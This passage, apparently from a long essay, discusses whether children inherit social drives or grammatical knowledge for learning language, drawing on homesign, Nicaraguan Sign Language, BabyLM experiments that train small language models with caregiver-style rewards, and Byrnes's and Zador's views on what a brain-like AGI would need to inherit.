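A preference for structure may not need to be strong, because small biases add up as a language passes from one generation to the next. In a model Smith built with Bill Thompson and Simon Kirby, each simulated learner combines what it hears with an inherited bias and picks the language that is more probable given both.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose everyone in a village uses the first-*is* rule, but one child in five in each generation hears too little to know which rule people use. Every child starts out thinking the main-clause rule is more likely, by 51 to 49. The children who can't tell therefore all choose that rule, and the rest copy their parents. After one generation, 80% of the village still uses the first-*is* rule. After ten generations 11% does, and after 20 about 1% does.

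A bias of 99 to 1 would give the same figures, as long as the other children had heard enough to overcome it. A gene that strengthened the bias would therefore bring no advantage, so natural selection would not favour it. For this reason, weak biases in Smith's model evolve quickly but never turn into rigid constraints. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* likewise concludes that only the smallest stable biases need to evolve.

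This depends on how children choose. If the uncertain children picked at random in proportion to their preference, with 51 in 100 choosing the main-clause rule, only about 51% of the village would end up using it. Researchers don't know how real children choose. But if they pick the likelier rule, a modern child who has heard only simple questions is in the same position as the uncertain children in the village, and even a faint preference would be enough to determine which rule she uses.

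The wish to communicate does affect this process. Smith reviews experiments in which adults learned a small made-up language and passed on what they remembered to the next person. When people only had to remember the language, it lost words until one label covered many things. When pairs also had to use it to understand each other, it developed separate parts for different aspects of meaning, such as colour and shape. Pairs who kept talking without new learners mostly kept an unrelated word for each thing. So the languages stayed expressive because people needed to be understood, and they became structured because learners preferred simplicity.

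Languages may not need new learners to become structured, though. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (2019), Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari had groups of four people take turns talking in pairs about a growing set of meanings. The languages they invented became structured even though no new learners joined. But the participants in all these experiments already spoke a structured language, so the experiments can't show what people would invent without one.

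### Children who invent their own signs

Some deaf children, called homesigners, come close to inventing a language from nothing. They can't hear enough speech to learn it and have had little or no contact with a sign language. Most grow up in hearing families and communicate with gestures. According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, their relatives use these gestures only with the homesigner.

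Even so, the gestures have some structure. Arnon and colleagues report that child homesigners in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua put gestures in a consistent order, usually with the object before the action, as in *grape eat*. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* reports that adult homesigners, like users of established sign languages, distinguish actions that somebody performs from events that just happen.

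The tendency to put the object before the action when gesturing need not come from innate grammar. When Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues asked hearing speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese and Turkish to describe events using only their hands, they used this order, although most of them would normally say the verb before the object. The order may reflect how people think about events.

Social reward doesn't seem to have produced the structure of homesign, the gesture systems that deaf people develop when they have no access to a sign language. Emily Carrigan and Marie Coppola reported in 2017 that mothers of adult homesigners in Nicaragua understood their children's descriptions of simple events less well than American Sign Language users who had never met them. If the homesigners had built their systems by keeping the gestures their mothers understood, the mothers should have done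 better than strangers.

There is a lot that homesigners don't develop on their own. A ball bouncing down a hill has a path (down) and a manner of moving (bouncing), and many established languages express these separately. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that Turkish homesigners combined the two in a single movement for about half of such events and showed only the path for about 35%.

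### A school in Managua

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, a school in Managua had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 by 1983. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* reports more than 400 by 1983, partly because its count includes a vocational school. Teachers had little success teaching the children Spanish, but the children gestured to each other, and their gestures developed into Nicaraguan Sign Language.

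Researchers divide signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language into cohorts by when they joined the community. The first cohort arrived with homesigns, and later cohorts learned from the signers already there.

| Feature | Where it first appears or becomes common |
|---|---|
| Consistent order of gestures | Individual homesigners |
| Stable vocabulary | First cohort |
| Using the position of signs to show that they refer to the same person or thing | Second cohort |
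| Furrowed brow as the main facial marker of *who*, *what* and *where* questions | Second cohort |
| Separate signs for path and manner | Later cohorts |

The evidence on path and manner comes partly from an experiment in which signers retold a cartoon about a cat that swallows a bowling ball and rolls down a street. Arnon and colleagues note that researchers disagree about the result. Other sign languages also use the furrowed brow, so signers could have borrowed it from abroad. *From Seed to System* argues against this because the few signers with foreign contacts belonged to the first cohort, which didn't favour it.

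Kocab, Senghas and Snedeker (2016), in *The emergence of temporal language in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, point out that each new group of children adds complexity that the adults evidently don't pick up, so older signers still use something like the earlier stages of the language. These adults went on socialising with younger signers and presumably wanted to understand them, so a wish to communicate doesn't explain why the children restructured the language and the adults didn't.

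Nativists take this as evidence that children bring grammar to the language around them, because the younger signers ended up with more structure than anyone had shown them. Nativists would also expect ways of putting one structure inside another, as in *the dog that is barking*, to appear early. Kocab, Senghas and colleagues (2023) studied these in *Potentially recursive structures emerge quickly when a new language community forms*. The title includes "potentially" because signers can express such meanings without a true embedded clause.

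Supporters of cultural evolution reply that no homesigner invented a full language alone. Creating one took a community and several waves of learners, as their models predict. Both sides can explain this pattern because they agree that children have biases but disagree about how strong and specific those biases are. Comparing the cohorts can't settle the disagreement, because later children joined at a different time and also had an existing sign language to learn from, and researchers can't rerun the history with just one of these changed.

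Homesigners seem to have a social drive to communicate, since they invent a way to do it, but they don't develop a full language unless other people use the same system.

### A taste for trees

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree, with words joined into phrases and phrases into larger ones. Humans may be unusually inclined to look for such trees. Tecumseh Fitch calls this tendency *dendrophilia*, and Arnon and colleagues describe it as a general ability to perceive nested structure and a strong preference for it. If dendrophilia exists, it is innate but not specific to language, so it would satisfy the fifth step of Chomsky's argument but not the sixth.

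A main piece of evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which macaques needed tens of thousands of trials to learn sequences that preschoolers learned in as few as six. The macaques saw the beginning of a sequence of positions, and a cue signaled whether to repeat it or reverse it. After A, B, C, the reversed ending was C, B, A. In the full sequence, the last item pairs with the first and the other pairs are nested between them, much as *cat* and *scratched* come between *dog* and *barked* in *The dog the cat scratched barked*.

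However, an animal can reverse a sequence by replaying it backwards from memory, without forming a tree. Humans may also differ from other animals in inclination rather than capacity. *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* reports that baboons can handle mirror-like sequences too, and suggests that humans are special in how readily they learn such structures.

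A 2020 experiment by Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues comes closer to the problem of the barking dog, because the training left several strategies open. Children aged three to five, American adults and Tsimane' adults in Bolivia all spontaneously chose a nested strategy, while monkeys did so only after more exposure. But the people could already talk, as in the macaque comparison. Testing homesigners on the same sequences would help, since they haven't had years of practice with a full language.

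Children might instead infer the tree structure of sentences from meaning. *The dog that is barking* refers to a single animal, and a child who thinks of the dog as one thing may group those words into one phrase. If so, an interest in what people mean would indirectly help her learn grammar. But people also find nested structure in music and in meaningless visual patterns, so meaning can't be the only source of such structure.

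A bias towards tree structures would be an exception to the pattern that Heyes and colleagues describe, because it changes how people learn rather than what they attend to. Nativists would go further and say the bias is specific to language. *The Distributional Learning of Recursive Structures* (Li, Grohe and colleagues, 2021) calls the ability to form recursive structures "almost surely innate", but says children have to learn where their language allows recursion. English speakers can keep stacking possessives, as in *my neighbour's sister's dog*, but can't stack *of* phrases as freely.

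The strong form of the social-motivation hypothesis depends on what its general-purpose learner includes. If the learner has no preference between the first-*is* rule and the main-clause rule, social drives won't supply one, and the strong form fails unless the speech children hear is more informative than the transcripts suggest. If the learner comes with a human preference for tree structures, children inherit more than drives, which is the weak form of the hypothesis. The weak form remains viable, and the extra inheritance it needs may be only a slight preference for grouping words, which many generations of earlier learners have already built into the language. The evidence leaves open whether that preference is specific to language.

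## What do language models learn with and without social rewards?

Unlike a child, a language model starts with no interest in people. It is a program that learns to predict words by guessing a hidden word in a piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts it slightly so that the right word becomes more likely next time. After enough text, it can write fluent, grammatical sentences. Companies train their chatbots on people's approval only after the models have learned to do this.

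A learner can therefore acquire grammar from text without a social drive. However, the training program does for the model much of what a drive might do for a child. It supplies the text and makes the model keep predicting it, so the model can't ignore it. The model also gets far more language than any child. Large models typically train on trillions of words, while *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts a child's experience at about 50 million words by age five, a rate at which hearing a trillion words would take about 100,000 years.

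### Learning from a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good models on much less text than usual. One track allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million, roughly what a child hears in one year and in ten.

The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as *The dogs bark* and *The dogs barks*, and the model scores a point if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. As of 6 May 2026, while that year's competition was still open, the best posted score for English was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job*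 (2026).

These models learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but less than people know. The gap is hard to interpret because part of it may come from the test rather than from a shortage of data. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report that some entries did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text.

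The models' training differs from childhood in other ways. They may go through the same text ten times. Less than a third of the standard 100-million-word collection is transcribed talk with children, and the rest includfilm subtitles, children's books and simplified Wikipedia articles. GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a child hears the words of a sentence in order. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust grammatical patterns from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that is plausible for a human mind.

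Replacing the Wikipedia articles with speech to children doesn't reliably help. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues found that a small model trained on 5 million words of child-directed speech matched one trained on 30 billion words of other text. But they tested the models on Zorro, a minimal-pair test limited to words that children hear. In a later study, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either child-directed speech or Wikipedia got the same score on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children, who might benefit from features of speech that transcripts leave out.

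### The question rule again

BLiMP mostly covers ordinary grammar rather than rules for which children hear little evidence. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested whether neural networks learn one such rule, the main-clause rule behind *Is the dog that is barking hungry?* They trained two types of network on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations between children and adults. The networks did not learn the main-clause rule reliably and tended to follow one based on word order instead.

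Language models may struggle with some grammatical rules even when they get more than a year's worth of words. In 2026, Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 10, 30 and 50 million words and tested them on PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs testing the rules that nativists cite. The model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall. The models barely beat chance on question formation at all three training sizes, even though 50 million words is about what a five-year-old has heard.

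Models trained on CHILDES also do badly on questions about two joined clauses. For example, *Which door will Anna paint and Ben repair?* is grammatical because it asks about the same thing in both clauses, while *Which door will Anna paint and Ben repair the fence?* is ungrammatical because it asks about something in only one. Nur Lan and colleagues found that the networks hardly did better than chance on similar pairs.

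Despite these failures, the networks may still be able to represent sentence structure. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2025 that transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, often learned the structural rule when trained to predict sentences from small artificial languages. But those sentences were much tidier than the speech children hear.

The failures don't show that grammar is innate either. The models lacked social drives, but they also had no sights, sounds or purposes to connect with the words, and they may have lacked a general preference for tree structures. Bazin and colleagues cautiously conclude that results from small models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

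### Giving a network a bias

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried adding a learning bias in 2025. They started from a statistical model that favours certain kinds of pattern, including repetition and nesting, and transferred its preferences to a neural network, a technique they call distillation. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers generate many small artificial languages, using the statistical model to decide which kinds of pattern should be common.
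2. The network tries to learn one of these languages from a few examples.
3. An algorithm adjusts the network's *starting* state so that it would have learned that language better, and then moves on to another language.
4. After many languages, the researchers keep the starting state and use it to begin training on English.

The network started learning English with no English words or rules, but it had become quick at learning the kinds of pattern that the artificial languages shared. It could learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, which ordinary networks do badly. After training on millions of words of English that parents had spoken to children, it predicted that speech slightly better than a network with an ordinary starting state.

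The network in this experiment inherited a bias but no social motive, and it got no replies. But the researchers chose which patterns to favour, and the advantage on real English was small. The experiment shows that a bias can make a network learn some structures from much less data. It doesn't show that children have this bias or that it would be enough to learn the question rule.

### Training a model on parents' replies

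If children learn grammar partly from how people respond to them, similar responses should improve a language model. Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi tested this in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, using moments when a parent asks a child to clarify, for example by saying "what?" They trained a program to predict which utterances would prompt such a request, and rewarded a language model for avoiding those utterances. The model then produced more grammatical sentences, but its scores on minimal-pair tests of grammar hardly changed.

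Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, extended this method to four kinds of feedback. *Communicative feedback* includes requests for clarification and acknowledgements such as "okay". In *structural alignment*, the adult reuses the child's sentence pattern, as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too". *Semantic contingency* means the reply is close in meaning to what the child said. *Affective feedback* expresses warmth or approval, as in "that's amazing!"

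The experiment had four stages:

1. Small models learned to predict the adults' side of conversations in CHILDES, using 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words.
2. Software labelled how adults had actually replied to children. For each kind of feedback, the researchers then trained a *reward model*, a program that looks at a child's utterance and predicts how strongly it would draw that kind of reply.
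3. Each language model produced its own utterances, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring utterances more likely.
4. The researchers tested the models on BLiMP and Zorro, and had each one generate up to 10,000 utterances, which other programs checked for grammar.

They repeated the procedure from several random starting points. With only 100,000 words of initial training, the models produced many non-words and the results were erratic. For the two larger conditions, the table shows how each reward changed the estimated chance that an utterance was grammatical, compared with the same model before rewards.

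| What the researchers rewarded | Change after 1 million words (percentage points) | Change after 10 million words (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Avoiding requests for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgement | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Parents rarely correct grammar, but some ordinary replies evidently contain information about it. Liu and colleagues think structural alignment helps because competent speakers more readily reuse well-formed patterns. A child who enjoyed hearing her own sentence patterns reused could learn from this without anyone intending to teach her.

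Rewarding warm replies made the models' grammar slightly worse. Parents are often delighted by what a child says even when the grammar is wrong, so their delight is a poor guide to grammar. The models also produced longer utterances, which offer more chances for mistakes, but the estimates in the table already allow for length. Liu and colleagues suggest that warmth may instead encourage children to vocalise more, which would fit the effects of mothers' smiles on babbling.

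The large drop under semantic contingency probably has a different cause. When a child says "he a lion", a parent may answer "yes, he is a lion". The reply is very close in meaning, so the reward model learns to score the faulty sentence highly. A child could compare the two versions and notice the missing *is*, but the language models were trained only on the score, not the reply.

None of the four rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. This makes the gains in the table less impressive, because a speaker can make fewer mistakes by keeping to safe sentences, without learning any more grammar. After training on structural alignment, for example, the models produced sentences such as "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey".

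Liu and colleagues reply that minimal-pair tests only partly overlap with the errors children make, so the models might have learned something that these tests don't measure. They also showed that the procedure can raise the scores when the reward directly favours grammatical sentences. But they had trained that reward on sentences from the tests themselves, BLiMP and Zorro, so we can't infer from its success how much a model could learn from a less direct signal.

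The reward models may also have been scoring unfamiliar material, because they were trained on children's utterances but then scored a model that had learned to talk like an adult. Their scores depended only on the words, but a parent who says "what?" may be reacting to a mumbled word or to a child calling a cow a dog. Parents' real replies could therefore be even noisier than the scores, or more informative because they include facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice.

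### Learning to converse

Other researchers have rewarded models for communicating. Lennart Stöpler and colleagues had one model summarise a passage and another answer a question using only the summary. They rewarded the first model when the second answered correctly. This changed how the first model wrote but didn't improve its scores on language tests.

Ziqiao Ma and colleagues got a better result with word learning. Their student model tried to continue a text, saw how a more advanced teacher model continued it, and received a reward for writing like a model at a later stage of training. It learned words better than models that only predicted text. Since the student also saw the teacher's examples, the reward may explain only part of the improvement.

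Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, tested whether conversation is better training material. They trained a model on 10 million words of three-turn exchanges between children and adults, then trained it further in several ways. In two versions, the model learned to prefer a fitting reply to a random one, using either real children's replies or ones written by a larger model. In four others, it produced its own replies and got rewards based on how they compared with a larger model's replies or how another model judged them.

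The last column of the table shows how often each model gave a child's actual reply a higher probability than an unrelated one. The BabyLM organisers trained the comparison model on the broader BabyLM collection, with corrections from a larger model.

| Training | BLiMP | Zorro | Choosing the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 56.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Plus preference for real replies | 55.6% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
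| Plus preference for artificial replies | 55.5% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| Plus one of four rewards | 55.1–56.4% | 62.5–65.2% | 60.6–63.7% |
| Comparison model | 72.2% | 77.7% | 58.1% |

The model trained on conversations was better than the comparison model at recognising a fitting reply and much worse at grammar. Further training on real replies improved the skill it directly targeted, but none of the methods raised the BLiMP score by half a point. Padovani and colleagues call the work a pilot. They didn't search for the best training settings, and some of the reward runs were unstable, so better rewards might do more.

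The BabyLM organisers saw much the same pattern in 2025, when they let entrants use a larger model as a teacher. They trained one GPT-2 model with a teacher's corrections and another without. The corrected model averaged 54.1 on language tasks and the other 55.4, though the corrected one did a little better on measures of how closely a model resembles people. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that no entry in the interactive track beat the best models trained only on text. The organisers stopped running it as a separate track in 2026, partly for that reason and partly because few people had entered.

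A model may need to learn a certain amount of language before it can benefit from conversation. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, asked a model trained on 100 million words what it liked to do in summer. It answered "What's the matter?" and went on to produce a quarrel, perhaps because much of its training text was film subtitles. The model's replies became more grammatical and coherent after it learned to prefer a larger model's rewrites of such replies. Models trained on less text improved inconsistently.

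### Parents who speak in paragraphs

In several of these experiments, a large language model plays the parent or supplies the child's lines. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) examines how realistic such conversations are by comparing real conversations with TinyDialogues, a collection that GPT-4 wrote for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15.

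The artificial conversations used a fairly realistic range of words, but their sentences were far too complete. In real conversations with children over three, 39% of utterances were fragments such as "on the table" and 14% were complex sentences with at least two verbs. In the artificial conversations for five-year-olds, 5% were fragments and 66% were complex sentences. The imaginary five-year-olds also made far fewer grammatical errors than real children, and each turn followed from the last much more neatly than in real conversations.

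These differences could affect what a model learns. A learner surrounded by long, complete sentences gets more evidence about grammar than a child does, and Bunzeck and Padovani suspect this is why some models trained on TinyDialogues do well on tests. A teacher model might also reward tidy written English where a parent would accept "more juice". In the 2025 experiment, real replies improved the model's choice of replies by about four points and artificial ones by less than one, which also suggests the artificial conversations lack something.

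The criticism applies less to Liu and colleagues and to Nikolaus and Fourtassi, who based their rewards on how real adults had replied to real children, so their results are more relevant here. Artificial conversations may also improve. Bunzeck and Padovani trained a small model on real transcripts, and it produced a natural proportion of fragments, though they haven't yet checked whether its conversations make sense.

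### Rewarding speech without a reason to speak

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues trained a very small language model on about 700,000 words that parents had said to infants. They then had it talk to Google's Gemini, which played the parent and separately rated how understandable each of the small model's replies was. Those ratings were the reward. The small model became more understandable, at least by Gemini's ratings, and its speech became more like a real child's, but its knowledge of grammar and word meanings didn't consistently improve.

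Xu and colleagues rewarded the model for being understood, which is not quite the same as giving it a wish to talk. The program made it reply on each of 25 turns, regardless of what happened on the previous one. A child who isn't understood can wander off, or follow her father around repeating a word until he understands.

All these reward studies test only the third job of a social drive, grading output. The researchers choose what the models learn from and prompt them to produce thousands of utterances, so a drive can't affect what input the models get or how much they practice. The studies therefore count against the idea that children learn the rules of grammar mainly from rewarding replies, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a drive helps by keeping a child listening and talking.

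Some BabyLM entries come a little closer to selecting input. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track hid the words that its model predicted least accurately, so the model trained most on what it hadn't yet learned. It averaged 58.3 on those tasks, compared with 57.3 for the organisers' best model. But it selected words by difficulty rather than by speaker, and its training text didn't include the voices or faces that a social preference would need.

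## Should a brain-like AGI start with drives rather than knowledge?

Engineers decide what a language model reads and how much it practises. A machine that learned by living in the world, as a child does, would need something of its own to guide it towards useful experience. Steven Byrnes thinks innate drives do this in animals, and that a *brain-like AGI* would need some too. He uses the term for a hypothetical AI with general intelligence whose learning and motivation work much like the brain's.

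### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region has to learn before it is useful. His *Learning Subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. At the start of life, its outputs help the animal no more often than random outputs would. Byrnes compares it to a memory, which is valuable but starts out empty. The subsystem does inherit its wiring plan and learning rules.

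The *Steering Subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it works from birth. It contains rules that suit the species, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and it sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward gaining status, so their fairly similar cortexes would learn very different things.

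The Steering Subsystem also needs its own senses. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, since the shape is often a bird of prey. Genes can't connect this reflex to the mouse's visual cortex, because the cortex may never learn to recognise such shapes, and which neurons would recognise them isn't fixed in advance. The reflex therefore relies on a simpler visual system in the brainstem. A baby's liking for voices and faces would need similar detectors, though these can be crude.

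### Does the cortex start out useless?

Byrnes has four main reasons for thinking so. One is that the cortex looks fairly uniform, although different parts of an adult's cortex handle vision, movement and language. A single learning algorithm could learn to do all of these if its parts received different inputs, just as engineers train transformers on text, images or music. Byrnes can't see how a uniform cortex could do such different jobs without learning them.

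Newborn behaviour provides another reason. If the cortex has to learn everything, something else must control whatever a newborn does well. Researchers whom Byrnes cites conclude that the cortex doesn't yet control eye, face or limb movements at birth. Older infants' skills are harder to interpret, because a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds and may have learned them.

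Byrnes's most specific argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons found in the cerebellum and some parts of the cortex. They combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways, and the neurons that receive their output learn which combinations are useful. Byrnes thinks the fine detail of this mixing is random. If he is right, genes can't specify in advance what the receiving neurons' inputs will mean, so those neurons have to learn. But the direct evidence comes from fruit flies, in which genetically identical individuals have different connections in a similar structure. He isn't sure that the same is true of vertebrates.

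Most of his confidence comes from the remaining reason, that the assumption has helped him explain many facts about the brain. This should persuade others less than it persuades him, since a clever person can find satisfying explanations within a mistaken theory.

A commenter on his post raised a good objection. Some animals that have never seen anything, because their eyelids were stitched shut, still have neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this would happen without *retinal waves*, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. The commenter answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex.

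The cortex may learn about edges from retinal waves, but genes arrange for those waves to happen, so the animal inherits a source of training data even if it doesn't inherit knowledge of edges. McCoy and Griffiths similarly trained a network on artificial languages before training it on English. A system can therefore "learn from scratch" and still have genes or designers shape what it learns through its early training data.

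### Evolution as a designer of rewards

Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, supports Byrnes's view in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He divides a learning machine into its architecture, its rules for learning from errors, and its *training signals*, which determine what counts as an error or a success. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. In 2016 he proposed that evolution has given the brain many specialised training signals, through which different parts of the cortex learn what an animal of that species needs to learn.

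Evolution selects animals by whether they leave descendants, but an animal can't learn much from that result because it comes too late. It needs earlier rewards. Food and warmth are obvious ones, but Marblestone also lists play and exploration, which are useful only later, and a human inclination to attend to other people's faces, voices and behaviour.

He cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A region full of special-purpose rules should need more cell types than a general learning system. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. This suggests that even a small brain uses many training signals.

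The count of cell types is indirect evidence, though. The brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, body temperature and reflexes, which would require specialised parts whether or not those regions trained the cortex. Marblestone himself says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and thinks testing them properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

### What fits in a genome

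Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, asked how much knowledge genes could write directly into the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, made a rough calculation:

1. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
2. To say which neuron a connection leads to, out of 10¹¹, takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.
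3. A full list of connections would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.
4. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome carries about 6 × 10⁹ bits.

By these figures the genome is about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, even if it did nothing else. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. He calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and concludes that genes must specify general rules for wiring rather than individual connections.

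The genome's limited size rules out only an inherited list of synapses, which few nativists believe in anyway. People sometimes also take it as an argument for drives over knowledge, but knowledge can be compact too. A grammar book of 2,000 pages, with 3,000 characters on each page, fills about 6 megabytes, less than 1% of the genome's 750. Genes don't store text, though, and nobody knows how many it would take to grow a circuit that followed even one rule in the book.

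Zador draws almost the opposite conclusion from Byrnes. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. He suggests that innate circuits in the brain's language areas could give children a scaffold for learning syntax and vocabulary quickly.

Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might learn in a way that the brainstem doesn't. This is a fair answer to Zador's examples of the colt and the mice, but not to his point about language areas, which are in the cortex. However, if the scaffold is only a wiring plan that makes some things easier to learn, Byrnes already allows for it, and the two disagree about language less than they seem to.

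### From infants to machines

The research on infants may seem to tell engineers how to build a brain-like AGI. Written out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What infants inherit for learning language is mainly motivational.
2. They inherit drives rather than knowledge because of how the cortex learns.
3. A brain-like AGI would learn in the same way.
4. So its designers should build in drives rather than knowledge.

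Nobody has shown that what infants inherit is mainly motivational. Sociable children can have lasting trouble with grammar, and no social drive explains why children prefer the main-clause rule for forming questions. The brain's proportions also suggest that humans inherited more than new motives. Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly Learning Subsystem, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

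Reynolds gives the clearest recent defence of this premise in *An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (2026). He argues that humans evolved a tendency to treat speech addressed to them, with its eye contact and rhythm, as especially reliable evidence, but evolved no special machinery for syntax.

Reynolds compares grammar to human echolocation. Some blind people learn to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, using brain systems that evolved for other purposes, so a complex skill doesn't need machinery of its own. The analogy shows that grammar could work the same way, but blind people have to train to echolocate, whereas nearly all children learn grammar without training. Reynolds proposes tests with newborns and in simulation that could prove him wrong. Byrnes cites Reynolds on attention to speech, and Reynolds cites Byrnes, so their agreement isn't two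 independent pieces of support.

In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas says that whatever evolution gives infants has very little to do with language. He thinks it concerns general problems of reasoning and learning that living things have always faced. If he is right, the most important thing infants inherit is more general than either a grammar or a social drive.

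Language is a poor example from which to generalise about how the cortex learns. Languages change so fast that genes have trouble adapting to them, which is a reason to expect little innate knowledge of language in particular. But solid objects have behaved in the same way since before there were brains, so an infant could easily inherit a good deal of knowledge about objects and no grammar.

The inference works better in the other direction. If the cortex starts out useless, it can't contain a working grammar, whatever studies of infants find. Byrnes's case that the cortex starts out useless depends mostly on anatomy and newborn behaviour and hardly at all on language, so it is only slightly weakened if premise 1 is false.

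A brain-like AGI would learn the way people do, more or less by definition, but it's unclear whether anyone will build one. Byrnes thinks that large language models won't lead to general intelligence and that researchers will eventually build something more like a brain. He guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could come sooner or later. Marblestone accepts that if language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Language models have already learned grammar without a social drive, so it's a serious possibility that they will be enough, at least for language.

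The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because "drives rather than knowledge" leaves out learning biases. The commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a brain would learn far too slowly without strong assumptions about what it is likely to find. Byrnes agreed that it needs them but pointed out that they don't have to be knowledge. For example, a convolutional network's bias is in its architecture, so its connections can still start out random. A designer who took the brain as a guide would therefore build in biases as well as drives.

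### Copying instead of inheriting

Engineers can also copy everything one network has learned into the next, an option evolution lacked. A mother who speaks English can't pass any of it on through her genes. Zador's full list of the brain's connections comes to about 460 terabytes, which is too much for a genome but not for a data centre.

Engineers already do this on a smaller scale. In *transfer learning*, they take a network that has learned one task, such as telling elephants from giraffes, and use all or most of its connections as the starting point for learning another. Zador points out that animals pass on far less from one generation to the next. Animals may depend on drives partly because they can't hand down what they know. A machine that starts with its predecessor's knowledge might have little use for a drive to listen to speech.

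This is the most damaging objection to the inference, and nothing Byrnes says about the brain really answers it. He rejects the idea that evolution "pretrained" the human cortex, but engineers could still pretrain a machine. The first machine in the line may still need drives, even if its successors don't, because it has no predecessor to copy and has to get its knowledge from somewhere else.

The bottleneck may also be useful. Zador suggests that it lets through only general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that a larger genome was possible, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. Engineers have imitated the bottleneck with a method, described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), in which a small network serves as the genome and generates the connections of a larger one. The bottleneck helps the larger network handle new cases while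 keeping its innate abilities.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared generated connections with ones that a network had learned directly. When networks learned a long series of tasks, the directly learned connections were much more complex in the modules for the most recent tasks, while the generated connections stayed simple throughout. But simple connections aren't an advantage in themselves, and the tasks were tiny, such as working out whether a sequence of signals contained an odd or even number of 1s. It would be rash to conclude from this that a future AGI should throw away most of what an earlier one had learned.

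### The case for built-in knowledge

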